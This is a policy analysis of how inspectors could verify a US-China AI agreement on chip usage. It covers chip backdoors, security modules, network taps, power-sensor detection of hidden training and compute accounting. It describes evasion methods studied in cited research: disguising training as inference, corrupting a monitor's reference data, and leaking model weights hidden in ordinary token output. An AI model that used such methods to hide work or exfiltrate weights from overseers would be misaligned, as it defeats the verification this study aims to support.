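The inspectors would have to find the backdoor by studying the design, and it could be tiny. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal for circuits that would check for a licence and switch off part of the chip if there wasn't one. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion, so each circuit would use fewer than one in two million of them. These circuits would be openly declared, but a hidden backdoor need not be any larger.

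A backdoor could also look like an ordinary mistake. If the circuit that generates random numbers were slightly predictable, Huawei might be able to work out the chips' private keys. Real mistakes are common enough to make this plausible. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. An inspector who found a flaw in an Ascend could seldom prove that Huawei had put it there deliberately.

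Inspectors could run test cases, hire expert attackers, and use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design has certain properties. Baker and colleagues consider such proofs laborious and hard to apply to complex hardware, but think AI could reduce the labor. A proof covers only the properties somebody thought to specify.

### Taking the keys away from Huawei

Even a sound chip will run dishonest firmware if the wrong party can approve it. The hardware vendor normally has that power, so inspectors would want Huawei's Ascend chips to stop accepting the company's signing key. Cryptographic systems commonly allow keys to be revoked, and Baker and colleagues suggest that the authority to approve firmware could pass to the Verifier. Beijing would be very unlikely to let Washington alone decide what software runs in Chinese data centres. Requiring signatures from both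 governments would be easier to accept, but either could then block an urgent security update.

The chip's hardware has to support a second root key. Huawei programs the root public key of its Kunpeng processors into fuses, which can normally be burned only once. If Ascend chips work the same way and have no spare fuses, only new chips could use a second key.

Each chip's own private key poses a separate problem, because a factory that installs the key can keep a copy. Inspectors could ask for every chip to generate its key internally while both sides watched, but they would then depend on the chip's random-number circuit, which could contain a backdoor.

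Inspectors would also have to examine the first code that runs when the chip starts, which manufacturers often burn permanently into the chip. A malicious version of this code could load firmware that produces false reports and still report the fingerprint of the approved firmware. Baker and colleagues think inspectors may need to image the memory that holds the code, though this memory is only a small part of the chip.

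### What Huawei and SMIC would have to show

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues doubt that anyone can verify an advanced chip after it leaves the factory. As of July 2025, they knew of no way to image tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers without destroying the chip, and no way to prove that two chips are identical. A state could therefore take dozens of chips apart and still not know what was in the ones it used. They conclude that states would have to verify such chips during manufacture. They expect companies and governments to resist this because it could expose some of their most valuable secrets.

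Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about delayering than Harack and colleagues, but the two groups disagree less than it seems. Harack and colleagues concede in a footnote that random inspection might work where a cheat has to alter a lot of hardware. They are pessimistic about cases where altering one chip is enough, and rightly, because a random sample would probably miss it. Neither group has a reliable way to find a backdoor in the design. Building the chip together would help more with that, because American engineers could ask why each circuit was there while Huawei could still change it.

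The two approaches would expose different secrets. Delayering would mostly expose Huawei's, because the company would have to hand over its design files for inspectors to interpret the images. SMIC would lose less, since analysts have already taken apart a 910C and published details of SMIC's newest process. SMIC would have much more to lose if American inspectors watched the chips being made. They would see how it prints fine patterns without the best machines, in addition to the yield figures they would get from a production audit.

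Huawei's files would also help American intelligence agencies look for weaknesses in chips that Chinese companies, and perhaps the Chinese military, use every day. Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosure may do less harm than it seems, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs. Even if that is true of trade secrets, it would not reassure a government worried about being hacked.

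A neutral body could examine the files instead. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) propose independent verification authorities and ways to share factory data without revealing all of it. They found that no single technique gives enough protection, and they recommend combining several and concentrating on the chips where an attack would do the most damage. An outside authority would need experts who understand leading AI chips, and most such experts have presumably worked for companies on one side or the other.

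### China's view of Nvidia

Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would face the same difficulty with Nvidia's chips. Beijing has already shown in the H20 dispute that it doesn't take the company's word about hidden functions. Chinese laboratories have had plenty of Nvidia chips to take apart, but the chips in the data centre might differ from those, so Chinese inspectors would also want to choose their own samples.

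Nvidia's security features are also weaker than an inspector would like. The H100 has a private key in hardware and supports Confidential Computing, but Harack and colleagues say Nvidia did not intend this version to resist sophisticated physical attacks. An American cloud company under inspection would have sole possession of its chips for years, which would give it time to try any attack. According to Baker and colleagues, Nvidia is one of several companies, including Apple and SpaceX, that have failed to implement secure boot robustly. They also reported in 2025 that Nvidia's AI chips lacked a separate security module and that the company had no programme to pay outsiders for finding flaws. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that many AI chips can already sign messages, but that it is unclear how well they would withstand an attacker, so the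 parties might need new chips.

Security can improve when a company works at it. In the early 2010s people regularly broke the iPhone's secure boot, but by 2024 publicly known methods worked only on phones whose software was years out of date. But Apple wanted to keep attackers out, so its success is weak evidence of how well a company would secure its products if its government might want a way in.

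### A small module that both sides design

The two countries could avoid disclosing whole chip designs if verification relied on only a small part of each chip. American and Chinese engineers would design a security module together and publish the design, and Huawei and Nvidia would both build it into their chips. The module would hold the private key, check the system software at start-up and sign the certificates. Baker and colleagues recommend much the same approach for monitoring devices outside the chip, which they say should be simple, open-source, identical for both parties and perhaps jointly developed. Open designs for this kind of security processor, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, already exist and could serve as a starting point.

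A module like this would be far easier to inspect than a whole Ascend chip. Experts from both countries could study the full design, and laboratories could delayer just that part of the chip. Each government would also have some reason to report flaws, since its own chips would share them, though an intelligence agency might prefer to keep secret a flaw it could exploit.

The weak point is the security module's connection to the rest of the chip. Even a trustworthy module can sign only the information it receives, and Huawei would still design the circuits that supply it. Those circuits could report that the approved software was running while the chip ran something else, or do some of the work where the module couldn't detect it. Baker and colleagues warn that a security module might even be a decoy, with no real control over the chip. Inspectors would therefore need to examine every connection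 between the module and the processor, and enough of the processor to be sure that nothing could bypass the module. Huawei could keep many details of its computing cores secret, but it would have to reveal more than the module.

Engineers could instead put the trusted part on a separate chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a "guarantee processor" that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. Ansari describes it as sitting between the AI chip and the outside world, so all data going in and out passes through it. The Ascend could then remain untrusted. The guarantee processor could also use older, coarser technology, which would make it easier to inspect. Harack and colleagues say laboratories can reliably image simple chips with large features. But an older chip might be too slow to handle a fast AI chip's traffic, and Ansari notes that nobody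 has yet determined how much this arrangement would slow the AI chip down.

Both versions would take years. Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms that measure computing, and that the new chips would need another four years to become widespread enough. A jointly designed module would presumably take at least as long, since rivals would have to agree on every circuit. China's self-reliance would help in one respect, because Beijing could order Huawei to include the module in a future Ascend. The millions of Ascend and Nvidia chips already in use would still lack it, so inspectors could monitor them only from outside, with devices such as network taps and power sensors.

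## Monitoring the chips from outside, and getting permission to do it

In off-chip verification, separate devices can record the data a chip exchanges and the electricity it draws, and inspectors can compare the recordings with the work the operator declared. This method doesn't rely on records the chip produces. If Huawei had hidden a backdoor in an Ascend, the chip could sign a false certificate, but it would still have to exchange data and draw electricity to train a model.

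Baker and colleagues think monitoring chips from outside avoids the worst security problems of on-chip verification but is less precise. Inspectors have to infer what a chip is doing, and a small amount of undeclared computing could fall within their margin of error. They still depend on the chip's designer for some facts, such as how fast the chip is and how its links carry data.

### Network taps

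A network tap copies data as it passes between machines. It would reveal the most next to the AI chip, where data moves to memory and neighbouring chips at terabytes a second, but engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre to fit it there. Between servers, the rate is closer to 100 gigabytes a second and the equipment is more standard, but a tap there misses whatever happens inside each server.

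Even at 100 gigabytes a second, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, or 8,640 drives a day, so it could keep only random samples. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the samples would include the small programs sent to the AI chips. Inspectors would re-run some of these programs on secure chips to confirm that the instructions do what the designer says. They would then check that the sampled traffic fits the declared work and nothing else. How to do this second check is still an unsolved problem.

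Huawei's large clusters use proprietary links, so inspectors would need Huawei's specifications to interpret the traffic, and probably its help to build the taps. Chinese inspectors would have the same difficulty with Nvidia's NVLink. A tap outside a Huawei supernode would miss all traffic among the hundreds of chips inside it.

Tapping only the cables that leave the data centre is easier, because they normally carry standard Ethernet traffic whatever chips are inside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that calculates hashes (short digital fingerprints) of all the data going in and out. The device sends inspectors only the hashes, and the operator stores the data. Later the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data in a secure facility for checking. If the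 operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

The design suits rivals because it contains no processor that both sides have to trust. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without any electronics, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that only hashes are leaving. The device also overwrites spare fields in the traffic with random numbers, in case the operator has hidden messages there. Each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two, so neither side controls the result.

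A boundary tap is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving, and doesn't detect the work itself. A patient operator might still get the results out by hiding them in a model's ordinary output. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token (a word or part of a word) could carry about 0.1 hidden bits, because the same model can give slightly different answers on repeated runs. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that gives identical answers every time would reduce the leak, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published code for this. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their device in software but have not yet built it.

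### Power sensors

Training has a recognisable power pattern. At the end of each training step, the chip updates the model's weights. This uses its memory heavily but its computing cores fairly little, so its power use dips briefly. Inference, which means running a finished model, does not update the weights.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. They then tried to disguise training. The best disguise made small updates to part of a model between stretches of inference, and the software caught it only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the dip in the trace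 raised that to at least 98%. The disguises they tried slowed training by 28–69%.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same type of chip but fitted the software only to recordings of permitted work and had it flag anything that looked different. On the test day, the software caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds and one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

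Kimpson's method would suit Chinese hardware because inspectors could make the reference recordings on the Ascends they were monitoring and wouldn't need their own. But the operator could corrupt those recordings. When Kimpson added a minute and a half of training to 28 minutes of reference recordings, the monitor missed one kind of disguised training completely, with no sign of a fault. Testing it with undisguised training would not have exposed the fault, because the monitor still flagged nearly all of that. Inspectors would have to be sure what the chips were doing during the recordings, which is the same problem the monitor is meant to solve.

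Both experiments used a single Nvidia chip, and Gargiulo and Kulp say it is not yet established whether their results carry over to other hardware. Work by Rahman and Tajdari, cited by Kimpson, gives some reason for optimism. They reached 98% accuracy across nine types of GPU, although they used the chips' own power readings, which an operator could fake. Someone would still have to repeat the tests on an Ascend, and then on a cluster of them. Even a perfect sensor of this kind would show only that a chip was training or running a model, not which model.

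### Re-running samples of the work

To find out which model the chips are training or running, inspectors would have to check the declared work. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Inspectors could choose two consecutive checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them with the declared code and data, and see whether the result roughly matches the second checkpoint. For a finished model, they could regenerate a random sample of its answers and compare them with the originals.

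A developer might try to fake the record, for example by joining pieces of different training runs. Inspectors could make this harder by requiring random starting weights and a random order of training data, and by checking that each checkpoint has memorised the data it saw most recently. Some experiments support these defences, but Baker and colleagues warn that the tests have been limited and that new attacks are possible.

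The repeat runs would take place in a trusted cluster. The inspecting country would supply and guard the chips so that it could trust the results. The inspected country would control everything that left the building, including cables, storage devices and radio signals, to keep its models secret.

Chinese hardware complicates this because different chips round numbers and order their calculations differently, so an Nvidia chip won't exactly reproduce an Ascend's results. Inspectors could put Ascends in the trusted cluster, but those might contain the backdoor the inspectors were trying to avoid. They could ask the developer to convert the code for American chips and accept small differences, which would at least limit a cheater to results close to the honest ones. Or they could emulate the Ascend in software on chips they trust. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that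 emulation would take roughly 10,000 times as much chip time as running the real chip. An hour of an Ascend's work would then take more than a year of chip time to emulate.

Baker and colleagues suggest combining these options. Inspectors could run most samples on Ascends surrounded by processors and network equipment they trust, then rerun some with converted code and a very few in emulation.

### Slowing the links between groups of chips

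In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder method that needs no access to code. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. Chips within a group could exchange data quickly, but the connections between groups would be too slow for them to train a large model together.

A rough calculation shows why this might work. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and that each token takes up 200 bytes once packaged for the internet. A group of 128 chips then needs to send out about 51 megabytes a second. To train a model with 100 billion parameters together, the groups might have to exchange 200 gigabytes after every step, at two bytes per parameter. That would take more than an hour at 51 megabytes a second, and a large training run has many thousands of steps.

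The limit works the same way no matter who designed the chips, although the group size would need adjusting. Since a 910C has about three quarters of an H100's computing power, 170 of them would match a group of 128 H100s. Huawei would probably still dislike the rule, because it would have to split its 384-chip supernode into three.

New training methods that need less communication could get around the limit. The limit also allows inference by design, so it wouldn't stop a country from releasing an untested model it had already trained.

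### Adding up the hours

Sensors and samples can leave gaps, so inspectors would also want to use compute accounting, which checks whether the declared work accounts for all the computing the chips could have done. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available over 90 days (10,000 × 90 × 24). If inspectors account for 95% of that and attribute the rest to measurement error, they could overlook 1.08 million chip-hours of computing, enough to run 500 chips for the full 90 days.

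The calculation also depends on how fast the chips are. If an Ascend were 25% faster than Huawei said, work that should take 100 hours would take 80, and the operator could use the other 20 for something else. If *e* is the error that inspectors accept and the chip runs at *s* times its stated speed, the operator can hide 1 − (1 − *e*)/*s* of the chip's time. The table uses the same 10,000 chips and 5% error.

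| True speed | Chip-hours the operator could hide | Equivalent in chips running throughout |
|---|---|---|
| As stated | 1.08 million | 500 |
| 10% faster than stated | 2.95 million | 1,364 |
| 25% faster than stated | 5.18 million | 2,400 |

Huawei would find it hard to understate the speed of a chip on open sale, because it wants to impress customers and they can run their own benchmarks. The risk of understatement is greater with a chip made only for the state. An inspector's benchmark would establish a minimum speed but not a maximum, since the chip could be set to run slowly during the test. To find the maximum, Baker and colleagues suggest delayering the chip to work out how many operations it can do in each clock cycle, and measuring the clock speed from its electromagnetic emissions.

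Accounting is difficult even with honest figures. AI chips are often idle while they wait for data, and they use anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their capacity. If inspectors assume that every developer is efficient, an honest but wasteful one will fail the check. If they are more lenient, a cheat can declare inefficient code, run a faster version and use the time saved for secret work. Power readings help, but the power a chip draws for a given amount of computation varies with the type of work, the temperature and the chip's age.

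### How soon any of this could work

The main studies agree that most of this technology isn't ready, but they differ on how soon it could be. Scher and Thiergart say that most methods need years of research, although they thought a team could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Harack and colleagues rate rules about computing in data centres as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort, using special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, expect that countries could introduce a basic system of guarantee processors fairly quickly and make it highly reliable later. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports an even wider range of expert opinion on hardware-based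 verification between rival states, from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

People could do some of the verification until the technology is ready. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology, and Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start with little preparation. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and look for cables that bypass a tap. But they can't tell by walking through a data centre which model its chips are running, so checking compliance with a rule about testing models before release would still require re-running computations or something similar. The 2026 power experiments are encouraging but don't solve that problem.

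### Who builds the devices, and what inspectors may see

All these methods require access to the data centre, and the host will suspect the devices of spying. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals such as power use to recover the structure and even the weights of AI models. A probe installed to detect training might therefore also reveal details of the model itself.

Baker and colleagues recommend a simple, shared design for the devices, but the host would still scan them and take a random sample apart. Recordings would stay on site, where inspectors would read them under escort, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

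Aarne and Petrie suggest that if the two countries couldn't agree on a joint design, each could build its own security processor to a shared specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one would be useless without a matching backdoor in the other. The part that compares the outputs would still need a casing that both sides trusted, perhaps one country's casing inside the other's.

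Because China can design and make its own AI chips, it can also make its half of such a pair, and Beijing wouldn't have to accept a sealed American device in its data centres. A security processor can use older technology, so making one wouldn't take up scarce capacity on SMIC's most advanced lines.

How much access inspectors need depends on the rule they are checking. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement that bans large training runs, which is much stricter than one about testing. Inspectors would initially have ongoing physical access to chips, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100s' worth of computing power, or about 21 910Cs, outside a monitored facility.

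Countries may also agree to inspections and then not use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and that state can't refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that no member has ever demanded one.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but in much more general terms. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Neither would give inspectors access to data centres. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Beijing called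 the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

Some Chinese scientists have gone further and called for funding for verification research. They did so in a 2024 statement from Venice by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western researchers. The signatories include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. But supporting research is a much smaller step than accepting American devices in Chinese data centres, and Chinese policymakers have also had doubts about strict rules. Baker and colleagues describe Beijing retreating from tougher AI safety proposals, amid discussion that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

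Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that promise, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

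None of these commitments, as announced, includes a way to verify it. The military one would be especially hard to verify, because a power meter or network tap in a data centre can't show whether an officer approved a strike. Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years of work.
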